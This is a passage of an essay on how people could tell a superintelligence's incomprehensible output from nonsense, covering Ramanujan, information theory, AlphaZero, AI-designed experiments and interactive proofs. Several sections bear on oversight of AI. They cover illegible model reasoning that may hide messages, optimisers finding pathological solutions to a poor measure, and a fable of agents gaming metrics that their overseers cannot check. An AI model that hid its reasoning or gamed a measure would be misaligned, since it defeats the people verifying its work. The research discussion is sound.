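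This experiment supports the part of Sperber's account that concerns trust. It doesn't test whether obscurity itself raises people's ratings, because the participants saw no clear statements for comparison. It was reasonable for them to trust a scientist more, since scientists are often right about things that laypeople can't follow. But their ratings were a poor guide to whether the statements made sense. A superintelligence with a reputation for brilliance would benefit from the same trust even if it malfunctioned and began producing nonsense.

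### Ramanujan's letter to Hardy

The opposite mistake, dismissing insight as nonsense, nearly happened in January 1913. Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Madras Port Trust, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy several pages of theorems without proofs. The novelist C. P. Snow, a friend of Hardy's, later wrote that two other leading English mathematicians had already returned Ramanujan's manuscripts without comment.

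Hardy almost did the same. According to the Institute of Mathematical Sciences in Chennai, he glanced at the pages, decided that Ramanujan was a fraud and went off to lecture and play tennis. But he kept wondering whether a fraud of genius was more or less likely than an unknown mathematician of genius. That evening he went through the formulas with his collaborator J. E. Littlewood, and by the institute's account they had decided before midnight that Ramanujan was a genius. Hardy remembered deciding faster, and in *The Indian mathematician Ramanujan*, a lecture he gave long afterwards, he was pleased that he "could recognise at once" what he had found.

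Hardy could assess the pages because he understood some of them. MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, reports that he recognised some formulas and found others scarcely believable. MacTutor's *8th February* quotes his reply, which sorted the results into those already known or easily derived, those that were new but mainly curiosities, and those that seemed new and important. He also asked for proofs, because he could not properly judge the work without them.

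Ramanujan's theorems on continued fractions, which are fractions whose denominators contain further fractions without end, were completely beyond Hardy. The Institute of Mathematical Sciences' *From Obscurity to Fame* quotes his conclusion that they "must be true", because otherwise nobody would have had "the imagination to invent them". In terms of likelihood ratios, a great mathematician was far more likely than an ordinary crank to produce such strange formulas. Hardy also thought that Ramanujan must be honest, since great mathematicians are more common than frauds of such skill.

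Hardy was right about Ramanujan and largely right about the formulas. In *Who Was Ramanujan?*, Wolfram checked the letter's results by computer and found them "essentially all correct". But the inference failed for some of what Ramanujan sent. In the same letter, Ramanujan claimed to have an expression for the number of primes below a given number, with negligible error. Hardy's Royal Society obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920* (1921), called the work on primes that Ramanujan did in India "definitely wrong". Ramanujan had found the main terms of the classical formulas by invalid methods, but his approximations were much less accurate than he thought.

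One false claim in the letter shows how little an expert's impression can settle. It concerns the numbers that multiply x, x², x³ and so on when the fraction 1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …) is expanded as a series. Ramanujan stated that the number multiplying xⁿ is the nearest integer to

(1/4n) × (cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n)),

where cosh and sinh are standard functions built from exponentials. For n = 1 this gives 1.98, and the true number is 2. The rule gives the right integer for every n from 1 to 19. At n = 20 it gives 7,337, and the true number is 7,336. Hardy called the claim "quite untrue" and also "extremely interesting". Anyone who admired the formula, or even tried the first dozen cases, would have accepted it.

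Ramanujan also sent a statement that looked like nonsense but was not. In his second letter he wrote that under his theory the infinite sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12, and joked that Hardy would direct him to "the lunatic asylum". A short version of the reasoning starts by calling the sum c. Then 4c is 4 + 8 + 12 + …, and subtracting its terms from every second term of c leaves 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, so this sum equals −3c. For x below 1, the series 1 − 2x + 3x² − 4x³ + … equals 1/(1 + x)², which approaches 1/4 as x approaches 1. So −3c = 1/4, and c = −1/12.

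Under the ordinary definition of a sum, these steps are invalid and the total is infinite. Mathematicians have since defined ways of assigning values to such series under which −1/12 is correct. But Hardy traced the errors about primes partly to Ramanujan's free use of series like this one. The same loose methods produced a correct result that looked odd and false claims about primes that looked respectable, so Hardy could not have told which were true by how they looked.

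All of this was weak knowledge by Bailey's definition, and Bailey could fairly say that Hardy's success proves nothing about the strong kind. Hardy's case is more relevant to knowledge that people can't grasp before they have to decide what to do. Hardy found good evidence in a single evening that Ramanujan's letter deserved serious work, and this led to Ramanujan coming to England. Hardy and others still needed proofs and calculations to learn which theorems were true.

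### Messages that look like noise

Hardy had familiar formulas to start from, but information theory shows that a meaningful message can contain nothing familiar and look exactly like noise to anyone who doesn't have the code. Claude Shannon, who founded the theory in the 1940s, measured the average information in a message by −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible message. This quantity is greatest when all the messages are equally probable. An efficient code therefore removes every pattern a reader could use to guess what comes next.

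Suppose a sender uses four symbols, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 uses an average of 1.75 binary digits per symbol, compared with two if every symbol gets the same number of digits. If each symbol is chosen independently, the digits of the coded message behave exactly like tosses of a fair coin. The first digit of each symbol's code is 0 half the time, because A occurs half the time. After a 1, the next digit is 0 half the time, because B is as common as C and D together. After 11, the next digit is also 0 half the time, because C and D are equally common. A reader without the code therefore can't tell the message from coin tosses, even though a reader with the code can recover every symbol.

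*The Physical Limits of Communication*, by Lachmann, Newman and Moore, extended this result to messages sent by light or radio. Shannon's formula for information is identical to the formula for entropy in thermodynamics, so a sender with a fixed average energy per message conveys the most information by using the arrangement of photons with the greatest entropy for that energy. The average number of photons in a state of energy ε is then 1/(e^(ε/T) − 1), with the temperature T measured in units of energy. Black-body radiation, the glow that an ideal warm object gives off, has the same distribution. An observer who doesn't know the code could not distinguish the message from that glow. Looking for patterns within a band of frequencies would not help, because an optimal code leaves no patterns there.

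The argument assumes a box with perfectly reflecting walls in which the sender can set up any arrangement of light. Lachmann and colleagues call it a thought experiment and do not show how anyone could build such a transmitter. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) adds that the result holds only if no light is lost on the way. Gas and dust between the stars block some frequencies more than others, so an efficient sender would avoid the most heavily blocked ones. Even an observer without the code could notice that the signal stops abruptly at the edges of those bands, where natural light would fade gradually.

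The result also assumes that the sender cares only about efficiency. Human languages are full of redundancy, which is why most people can read "mst ppl cn rd ths". A superintelligence that wanted people to understand its claims would have reason to keep that redundancy. Text that looks like noise is more likely when people read something meant for another reader, such as messages between machines.

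The theory therefore supports only part of Bailey's argument. It shows that people can't dismiss a text as empty just because they find no pattern in it. The random sentences in Pennycook's experiments were the reverse case, with plenty of grammatical structure but no message. The theory also doesn't show whether a message is true, and even a perfectly coded message can be false.

### Patterns that take too long to find

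A text can also contain a simple pattern that no one has time to find. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Cryptographers call the generator secure if no observer with a realistic amount of computing time can guess noticeably better than chance whether they were given its output or truly random digits of the same length.

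With unlimited time, anyone who knew the generator could detect the pattern by trying every seed. A seed of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried 10¹⁸ per second would need about ten trillion years to go through them all. But someone who is given the seed can run the generator and confirm the pattern in moments. People's ability to recognise structure may therefore depend on whether the source gives them the right hint.

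No one has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most cryptographers believe there are. The definition limits only the observer's computing power and does not cover concepts that a mind could never form. For Bailey's problem, it therefore supports only the claim that people may miss real structure because they lack time, not that they would miss it forever.

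In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Marc Finzi and colleagues measure how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data. Among all models that run within a fixed time, they choose the one that minimises the length of the model plus the average length of the data when compressed with it. The length of that model is the "epiplexity", the structure that such an observer can learn. The remaining length is what still looks random to that observer. Secure pseudorandom output has almost no epiplexity for anyone without the time to break it, even though a short program produced it.

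This makes precise the idea that the same text can be rich in structure for a strong mind and noise for a weak one. It doesn't measure truth, though, because a long fictional history whose family trees and invented laws all fit together would also contain a great deal of structure to learn.

### Unreadable reasoning in language models

Language models already produce text that looks like nonsense but may not be. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the working looks like. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined the working of 14 such models. Most of them, though not the Claude models, produced passages that neither people nor other AI systems could follow, even though their final answers were readable. The working tended to become less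 legible on harder questions.

Jose then tested whether the unreadable text helped. When he made a model answer using only the legible parts of its working, accuracy fell by 53 percent. This suggests that the unreadable parts contributed something, although a model may do badly with any working that has pieces missing. When he had a model attempt the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more or less successful than the others. If the unreadable text were a more powerful way of thinking, one would expect it to go with better answers. Jose left several possibilities open, including hidden messages and leftover habits from training that do nothing.

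Readable working can mislead in the other direction, because a model can give a right answer after working that is irrelevant to it. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a standard search procedure. They trained other models on steps that belonged to different mazes. These models solved mazes about as well, and sometimes did better on kinds of maze they had not met in training. Their written steps followed a recognisable format but did not explain the answer. The models were small and the task was narrow, so the result may not carry over to large models.

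In both studies, the researchers removed text, repeated attempts or swapped the steps, then compared the answers with correct ones. They had to intervene this way because reading more carefully would not have told them whether the text affected the answers. AI systems have since written mathematical proofs that people struggle to read, and a program can check some of them line by line.

### Do smarter minds look more coherent?

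Bailey's puzzle was about minds as well as texts. An informal survey that the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein ran in 2023 suggests that a superior mind may not behave in a more orderly way than a broken one. He asked people he knew in machine learning and neuroscience to rank a list of animals, people, organisations and machines. Some ranked them by intelligence, and others by coherence, meaning how far their behaviour seems to serve a single well-defined goal. The entities that seemed more intelligent to one group tended to seem less coherent to the other.

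The survey was small and measured impressions. People may also see more conflicting goals in a university than in an ant because they know more about universities. *The Hot Mess of AI*, which Alexander Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published in 2026, measured incoherence in language models instead of relying on impressions. They had models attempt the same tasks repeatedly and split each model's errors into bias, the error that remains when the answers are averaged, and variance, the scatter of the answers around their average. Incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

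Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance, so its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more their failures came from inconsistency between attempts. The effect of model size varied between experiments, but in several, the larger and more capable models were less consistent. Inconsistent output is therefore poor evidence that a system is less capable than a more consistent one. A system can also be consistently wrong, and a model that always answers 13 when the correct answer is 10 would look reliable to anyone who didn't know the answer.

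## Can results show that an unexplained idea is sound?

People who can't judge an output by looking at it can still act on it and see what happens. Allen Smith proposed this in September 1998, and Bailey quoted him in a reply on the 25th. Smith wrote that a superintelligence is sane if it can say "do such and such to reach this goal" and its ideas work. If they don't, "it's nuts". He regarded this as simply the scientific method.

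Smith restated the objection in a message that Bailey quoted on 28 September. A superintelligence might be unable to explain how it reached a conclusion because people could not follow the explanation. If the conclusion works anyway, Smith argued, the machine is sane and its model of the universe is valid by the standards of the scientific method.

We can quite safely infer that a machine is sane if its instructions work repeatedly, even if nobody knows why they work. Suppose that a sane machine's instructions work 90 percent of the time, and that a broken machine's instructions work 20 percent of the time, by luck. Each independent success is 4.5 times as likely if the machine is sane as if it is broken. Someone who initially gave the machine a 1 percent chance of being sane should raise that to about 48 percent after three successes in a row, and to about 95 percent after five.

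Success is weaker evidence that the machine's model of the universe is true. Many Victorians believed that foul air caused cholera, and this belief helped persuade London to build sewers to carry the stench away. The sewers reduced cholera by keeping sewage out of the drinking water, so a false theory had led to a good policy. More varied tests would have exposed the error, because perfuming the streets, for example, would not have prevented cholera.

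### Does Bailey's reply change the subject?

Bailey replied that Smith's test would work only for weak knowledge, which people could acquire on their own with enough time and effort. If validating a claim requires understanding it, as Bailey assumed, then any claim that passed the test would be one that people could understand.

Bailey had already defined strong knowledge as beyond human recognition on 17 September, before he answered Smith, so he did not introduce the definition in his reply to escape the objection. The main problem with the reply is that it assumes what Smith denied. Smith had described people who validate a conclusion without understanding it, and Bailey inferred from their success that they must be able to understand it.

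If a machine listed forty chemicals and the amount of each, and patients who took the mixture recovered from a fatal disease, people would have excellent evidence that the mixture works, even if nobody could work out why in the next ten thousand years. If people could never grasp the reason, this would not be weak knowledge by Bailey's own account, because they could not have acquired it on their own. He could call it weak only by defining strong knowledge as whatever people can't recognise, which would make his claim empty.

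He could better answer that the recoveries confirm a plain statement, that the mixture cures the disease, but do not test the theory behind it. This is correct, and it limits what Smith can claim about the machine's model of the universe. But the patients need only the plain statement, and a broken machine would be very unlikely to produce it. Cures would also leave part of Bailey's original question unanswered. They would show that the machine was not broken, but not that its knowledge was strong, because a weak superintelligence two hundred years ahead of human science might cure people just as well.

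### Predicting the end without predicting the moves

People can have a definite expectation about what a system will achieve even if they can't follow its reasoning. Yudkowsky, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), explained this with a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too poorly to tell their levels apart. To predict either player's next move, he could only guess the move that looks best to him, so he would make the same prediction for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a belief about how the game will end. He expects Kasparov to win, and a great many possible final positions would prove him wrong.

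He gave a second example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. To do so, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, drives competently and knows the way. In a comment on the essay, a reader named Richard compared both cases to a thermostat. A person who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are there. Richard added that an observer can detect a control system inside a sealed box if the result stays the same while the actions vary. Applied to Bailey's puzzle, this means that people could find evidence that a machine is competently pursuing something even if all its actions baffle them.

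The article *Vingean uncertainty* describes a state of mind in which an observer is less sure of a system's exact actions but more sure of their outcome. It compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, the observer assigns a probability to every legal move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. Suppose winning requires finding the one right move out of twenty on three occasions, and the observer thinks all twenty are equally likely each time. RandomBlue will find all three in about one game out of 8,000, while Deep Blue may find them nearly every time.

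RandomBlue is a good model of a superintelligence that has broken down. An observer can't tell it from Deep Blue by any single move, only by the results. Surprise alone is no evidence of insight, because an unexpected move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that the observer missed, while one from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* similarly notes that a system could be less competent than people and still unpredictable to them if it searches among options they handle badly.

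People had confidence in Kasparov because of the games he had already won. Nobody has that confidence in an unfamiliar machine at first, so it has to produce results before people can give its strange moves the benefit of the doubt.

### Move 37

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised Lee and the commentators, some of whom wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call the move exceptionally strong and treat it as a prominent example of machine knowledge that people lacked.

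AlphaGo won the match by four games to one. In the game it lost, Lee found a brilliant move, and AlphaGo followed it with several strange moves that were mistakes. Within a few days, the same program had thus made both good and bad moves that baffled people, and what happened on the board, rather than how strange the moves seemed, showed which were which.

A single win is still poor evidence about a single move. A game of Go often lasts more than two hundred moves, and AlphaGo could have won in spite of move 37. To test the move itself, strong players or programs would have to play many games from the position before it, half starting with move 37 and half with the move experts preferred, and compare the results. This is easy in Go because anyone can recreate the position.

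### Teaching grandmasters what a machine had found

Schut and colleagues wanted to know whether people could learn such ideas after a machine had found them. They studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without human games.

AlphaZero chooses a move by comparing many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the line of play it preferred and one it rejected, and recorded the activity inside its neural network at each position along both. They then looked for a pattern of activity that was stronger along the preferred line than along the rejected one and involved as few of the network's units as possible. They treated each such pattern as a possible concept and kept it only if it passed two checks. The concept had to contain information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and another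 AI system had to improve faster at positions that used the concept after seeing examples of it.

In one example, most players would continue attacking the weakened black king with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

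Schut, Tomašev and colleagues turned the concepts into puzzles for four leading grandmasters, including former and current world champions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the earlier version of the study, reports that each player worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

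| Player | Score before teaching | Score after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

The players' average score on the puzzles rose from 24 percent to about 47 percent, which is encouraging but not conclusive. If the phases were equal in length, each player saw at most sixteen puzzles per phase, so the smallest gain was about one extra puzzle. Some of the improvement could also have come from practice. Schut and colleagues describe one case in which the player did not learn the concept.

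The grandmasters got credit for choosing AlphaZero's moves, so their scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. A player could learn to imitate a broken program in the same way. The evidence that the grandmasters learned good chess is that AlphaZero wins, which is Smith's test again. AlphaZero's results gave people grounds to trust its moves before anyone could explain them, and some understanding came later. Bailey thought the explanation had to come before the trust.

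Bailey would call all of this weak knowledge, since the grandmasters learned some of it. Schut and colleagues could hardly have found anything else, because they discarded concepts they could not teach to another AI system. If AlphaZero uses concepts that no one could ever learn, this filter probably removed many of them, even though AlphaZero would still have won games with them.

### Experiments that looked wrong

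Physics has fewer clear successes than chess, but AI-designed experiments have passed a comparable test. A gravitational-wave detector measures tiny changes in distance caused by a passing disturbance in space-time, such as one from two colliding black holes. The existing LIGO detectors in the United States send laser beams back and forth along two perpendicular arms, each four kilometres long.

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program that searches for better detector layouts. The search starts with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that can become many different detectors depending on its settings, since a perfectly transparent mirror is the same as no mirror. Even a three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable settings. The program adjusted them to increase the simulated sensitivity, with penalties for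 layouts that would put too much laser power through a component. Krenn and colleagues compared the results with Voyager, a next-generation LIGO design, whose settings they also optimised so that a new layout could not outperform it through better tuning alone. About fifty layouts outperformed it. The best one for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was 4.1 times as sensitive on average. A detector that can sense events 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times the volume of space (4.1³), so it should detect about 69 times as many events.

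Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* quotes Rana Adhikari, who had helped to optimise LIGO, saying that the AI's first layouts had "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything". He would have told a student who brought him such a design that it was ridiculous. His team needed months to understand one of the designs, which added a three-kilometre ring for the light to circulate in before it reached the detector. It apparently reduced quantum noise with a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15 percent more sensitive all along if its builders had known of the idea.

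Krenn and colleagues tested these designs only in simulation. The results are reasonable evidence because physicists understand the laws in the simulator, even when they don't understand the layout. But a simulator can't reveal an effect that its programmers left out. The main comparison covered quantum and laser noise, and a separate analysis covered heat-related noise.

In another of Krenn's projects, his student Soren Arlt used a program to look for a simpler way to entangle two particles (put them into a shared quantum state) that had never interacted. When Krenn saw the result, he was "convinced that it must be wrong". But his team's separate calculation showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a group led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported having built the experiment successfully.

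### What a test by results needs

Go, chess and optics suit Smith's test unusually well. People know what they want from the system, soon find out whether they got it, and can try again, and the system can't easily raise its score without doing what they want. The test can fail if any of these conditions is missing.

Testing an idea by its results can be slow. Construction of LIGO, a gravitational-wave detector, began in 1994, and it detected its first wave in 2015. If physicists could test a new design only by building the whole detector, many of those who approved it would retire before learning whether they were right.

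Political advice often can't be tested repeatedly. Suppose a machine recommends a treaty to prevent a war that has a 20 percent chance of breaking out, the two countries sign, and there is no war. Even if a good treaty were certain to work, peace would be only 1.25 times as likely with it as with a useless one. Ten comparable crises that all ended peacefully would raise this likelihood ratio to about 9, but no two crises are quite alike, and governments can't restart one to see what would have happened without the treaty.

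A design can score well on a poor measure without being good. Krenn and colleagues calculated sensitivity at a hundred frequencies across each range, because using fewer often led to "pathological solutions". If a program is scored at only a few frequencies, it can produce a layout that is extremely sensitive at exactly those frequencies and poor everywhere between them. The physicists could spot this because they understood what a detector is for, but people without that understanding would have mistaken the high score for success.

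Vincent Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines a case where the weaker party can't notice that a measure of success has become misleading. In its fictional memoirs, humans work on behalf of ants. One group enjoys killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so it builds vast anteater farms and releases the animals next to colonies to spear them. The number of dead anteaters rises while some ants get eaten, and the ants can't see what is wrong because nobody could explain to them what an anteater farm is.

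Conitzer's last memoir is about the goal itself. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Engineers could build the spaceship and measure its speed, but the ants have no opinion on such travel and could not say whether the project had succeeded. Conitzer doubts that there is even a fact about what they would want, because they would have to be different creatures to understand the question.

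In another of the memoirs, a fungus is killing the ants, and the humans are allowed to take only actions that ants can recognise, such as leading a sick ant away. They are not allowed to develop a medicine, and many colonies collapse. The ants could never understand an antifungal drug, but they could experience the survival of their colonies. They would have done better to insist on recognisable results than on recognisable methods. People could make the same distinction when they set rules for a superior mind, if they can name the results they want and notice harmful side effects.

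### Knowledge that makes no visible difference

Smith's objection puts Bailey in a dilemma. If strong knowledge makes a difference that people can observe, they can test it by its results, at least in principle. If it does not, it is unclear what they would lose by ignoring it.

Bailey could reply that people can cause a real loss without being able to see it. Perhaps no human observation could ever settle whether lobsters feel pain, but a superior mind might know. People who dismissed its answer as nonsense would never notice their mistake, but the lobsters might suffer for it. The reply is right that something can matter even if it makes no difference that people can observe, but this applies to few claims. Most of what people hope to get from a superintelligence, such as medicines, machines and accurate forecasts, would make a difference they could see.

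In harder cases, people can observe a result but can't tell whether it is good. They might ask a machine to improve their society and find, twenty years later, that they approve of what it has done. Their approval is some evidence that the changes were good, as it is when adults are glad that someone made them learn to read. But members of a cult are often glad to have joined. If the machine's work has changed the standards people judge it by, their approval is no longer an independent test. They can still check outcomes they already cared about before the changes, such as whether fewer children die.

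Where good results would come too late, people can look for earlier ones. Physicists who doubt a new detector design can test one component on a laboratory table before building the four-kilometre arms, because they know how the component should behave if the design is sound. People who don't understand a claim may have to ask the machine which early signs to look for, and a broken or dishonest machine could name signs that would appear anyway. To guard against this, they can write down beforehand what they would expect to see if the claim were false, and give the machine credit only where its predictions differ from theirs and come true.

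## What can a weaker mind verify about a stronger one?

Some claims come with evidence that people can check without acting on the claim and waiting to see what happens. For example, the number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn takes twenty-three divisions, but someone who is given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication.

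The difference is enormous with larger numbers. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by hand takes 90,000 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding, which a patient person could finish in a week. Nobody knows how to recover the two primes from their product in a reasonable time on today's computers. If a machine produced them, people could confirm the answer by multiplying, without knowing how the machine found it or whether the machine was reliable.

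Computer scientists call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. The verifier's job is easy here because the claim is that something exists, and the prover can produce it. Checking that something doesn't exist is harder. Suppose a machine reports a round trip through 50 towns as the shortest possible. People can measure that trip, but there are about 3 × 10⁶² others, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that would show, for every map, that none of the others is shorter. Verifiers can sometimes check such claims anyway by asking the prover questions.

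### Two balls and a colour-blind verifier

Roberts compared strong knowledge to the colour blue, which nobody can explain to a blind person. Computer scientists use a similar example to show what questioning can achieve. A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a woman tells him that one is red and the other green. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He then shows her the balls again and asks her whether he swapped them.

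If she can see a difference, she will be right every time, but if she is only guessing, her chance of answering 20 rounds correctly is 1 in 1,048,576. If he initially gave her claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true, he should think it about as likely as not after 20 correct answers. After 30, he should be 99.9 percent sure, though he still won't know what red looks like.

The test works only if he decides by coin toss whether to swap the balls and she can't see him do it. If he swapped them every other round, she could learn the pattern, and if there were a mirror behind him, she could watch his hands. Even when run properly, the test doesn't prove her claim that the balls differ in colour. She might be telling them apart by a scratch he has missed, so he learns only that they look different to her.

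In an interactive proof, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover, however clever or dishonest, may have more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Repeating the questions makes that chance as small as the verifier likes.

### How far questioning can go

The theorem IP = PSPACE establishes exactly which yes-or-no questions a verifier can settle in this way. The verifier can toss coins, but the number of steps it takes may grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The prover has unlimited computing power, and the verifier has no reason to trust it. IP is the set of questions that such a verifier can settle by questioning such a prover. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length,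 however long the computation takes. The theorem is that the two sets are the same.

PSPACE includes the question about the 50 towns and many questions about games, such as whether White can force checkmate within a given number of moves on an enlarged board. A computer can work through the lines of play one at a time and reuse the same memory for each.

The proof of the theorem builds on a method for checking enormous sums, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed and Adi Shamir extended to all of PSPACE. A small example shows how a verifier can use it to detect a false claim. A prover claims that x + 2xy + 3y, summed over the four combinations of x and y being 0 or 1, equals 11, when the true total is 10.

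1. The verifier asks for the total over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 4x + 3, which gives 3 and 7 when x is 0 and 1, making 10. The prover needs 11, so it has to give a false formula, such as 5x + 3, which gives 3 and 8.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 6. The prover's formula gives 33, so the prover must now defend 33 as the total over y when x is 6. The true figure is 27.
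3. The verifier asks for the remaining formula in y. The true one is 6 + 15y. The prover offers 9 + 15y, because 9 and 24 add up to 33.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 4. The prover's formula gives 69. The verifier puts x = 6 and y = 4 into the original formula, gets 66, and rejects the claim.

A lying prover escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick a number at which the false formula agrees with the true one. For example, 5x + 3 and 4x + 3 agree only when x is 0. If the verifier picks from a thousand numbers, the prover has at most about two chances in a thousand of getting away with a lie over the whole exchange.

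The verifier could have added up four combinations itself. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, but the conversation takes only 100 rounds. The formulas in real problems are usually curves, which can cross more than once, so the verifier picks from a larger range of numbers. If no two curves cross more than three times and the verifier picks from a billion numbers, a liar has about one chance in three million of going undetected.

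Bailey's premise that people must understand a claim before they can validate it is therefore false for this class of questions. The verifier gets excellent evidence for the total but doesn't learn why it is that number. The theorem also shows that questioning a single prover cannot settle anything outside PSPACE. And it applies only to questions in exact mathematical form, so it doesn't help a doctor who can't express the question of whether a drug is safe as a sum.

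### A powerful stranger with no shared language

In an interactive proof, the prover and verifier share a language, which Bailey's humans might lack. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) imagined an extraterrestrial, Alice, contacting a human, Bob, who doesn't know her language and has limited computing power. They asked what Bob could gain from her. This is the closest formal counterpart of Bailey's problem, because Bob has to get something useful out of messages that look like gibberish to him without being taken in by real gibberish.

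Bob wants to answer a set of yes-or-no questions. Juba and Sudan call Alice helpful for those questions if some efficient program, not necessarily Bob's, can talk to her and get the right answer to each question with probability at least 2/3. The program must be able to do this whatever anyone has said to Alice before. This last condition matters because Bob will send many clumsy messages, and it rules out an Alice who stops cooperating after one.

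Their main theorem concerns the hardest questions in PSPACE, known as PSPACE-complete, into which a computer can efficiently translate all the others. For any such set of questions there is a single strategy for Bob with two guarantees:

- With every helpful Alice, he gets the right answer with probability at least 2/3. His expected running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, although the power can depend on which Alice he meets.
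- With any Alice at all, including a broken or malicious one, he gives a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3.

He can make both kinds of error as rare as he likes by repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer.

Bob tries every program that might serve as an interpreter between him and Alice, in an order that gives each one more and more time. With each program, he treats the translated Alice as a prover and questions her as in an interactive proof. A wrong translation produces answers that fail his checks, so he moves on until he reaches a right one, whose answers pass. He doesn't have to trust Alice or the interpreter, because the checks would expose a false answer from either.

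This stops working outside PSPACE. Suppose a class of helpful Alices includes a version of each Alice for every language reachable by a fast, reversible translation. Juba and Sudan prove that for questions outside PSPACE, every Bob with limited time will fail with at least one Alice in the class. Somebody else could learn the truth from her, but she misleads this Bob. For example, two Alices might know all the same answers, but one uses 1 for yes and the other uses 1 for no. Bob soon finds out which one he is talking to if he can check answers, but otherwise both readings may fit everything he hears.

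For questions in PSPACE, then, people can tell an incomprehensible mind from a broken one, contrary to what Bailey thought. If PSPACE contains questions too hard for efficient computers, as most experts believe but nobody has proved, Bob gets answers from Alice that he could not have worked out alone. Juba and Sudan add that he has not necessarily learned her language.

But the guarantee protects Bob much better against false acceptance than against false rejection. If Alice is useless, no interpreter will help, and Bob can finish only by working out the answer himself, which may take exponentially long. If he gives up before then, he won't know whether she was useless or he just hadn't reached the right interpreter.

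The search can also take decades when Alice is helpful. Juba and Sudan describe an Alice who ignores every message that doesn't begin with a secret password. If the password has 40 binary digits and Bob tries a thousand a second, he will need up to 35 years. They prove that no strategy can avoid this kind of delay for every possible Alice, unless PSPACE problems turn out to be easy. In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (2010), Juba and Sudan name inefficiency as a principal criticism of the earlier result. A superintelligence trained on human language would be a far easier case, since people could start with a good guess at the interpreter.

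Juba and Sudan also suggest how Alice could show that her messages are more than noise. She puts a secret number through a one-way function and sends Bob the result, which looks random to him. She then sends the secret number, and he can confirm that it produces the whole of the earlier message. Random noise would almost never pass this check. Passing it is evidence that Alice is sane, but not that she is superior, since she could do it without being any cleverer than Bob.

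Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, extended the idea from mathematical questions to goals of any kind. In their everyday example, a computer has to use a printer without knowing which format it accepts. The computer can try one format after another, as long as it can detect whether the page printed properly. They call this ability "sensing", and they prove that a user who can sense progress can achieve the goal with any server that could help some user. They also prove that sensing is necessary for goals the user pursues only once. This makes Smith's 1998 objection precise, because it shows that people can do without a shared language but need some way to tell whether they are getting what they want.

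### Two machines and a human judge

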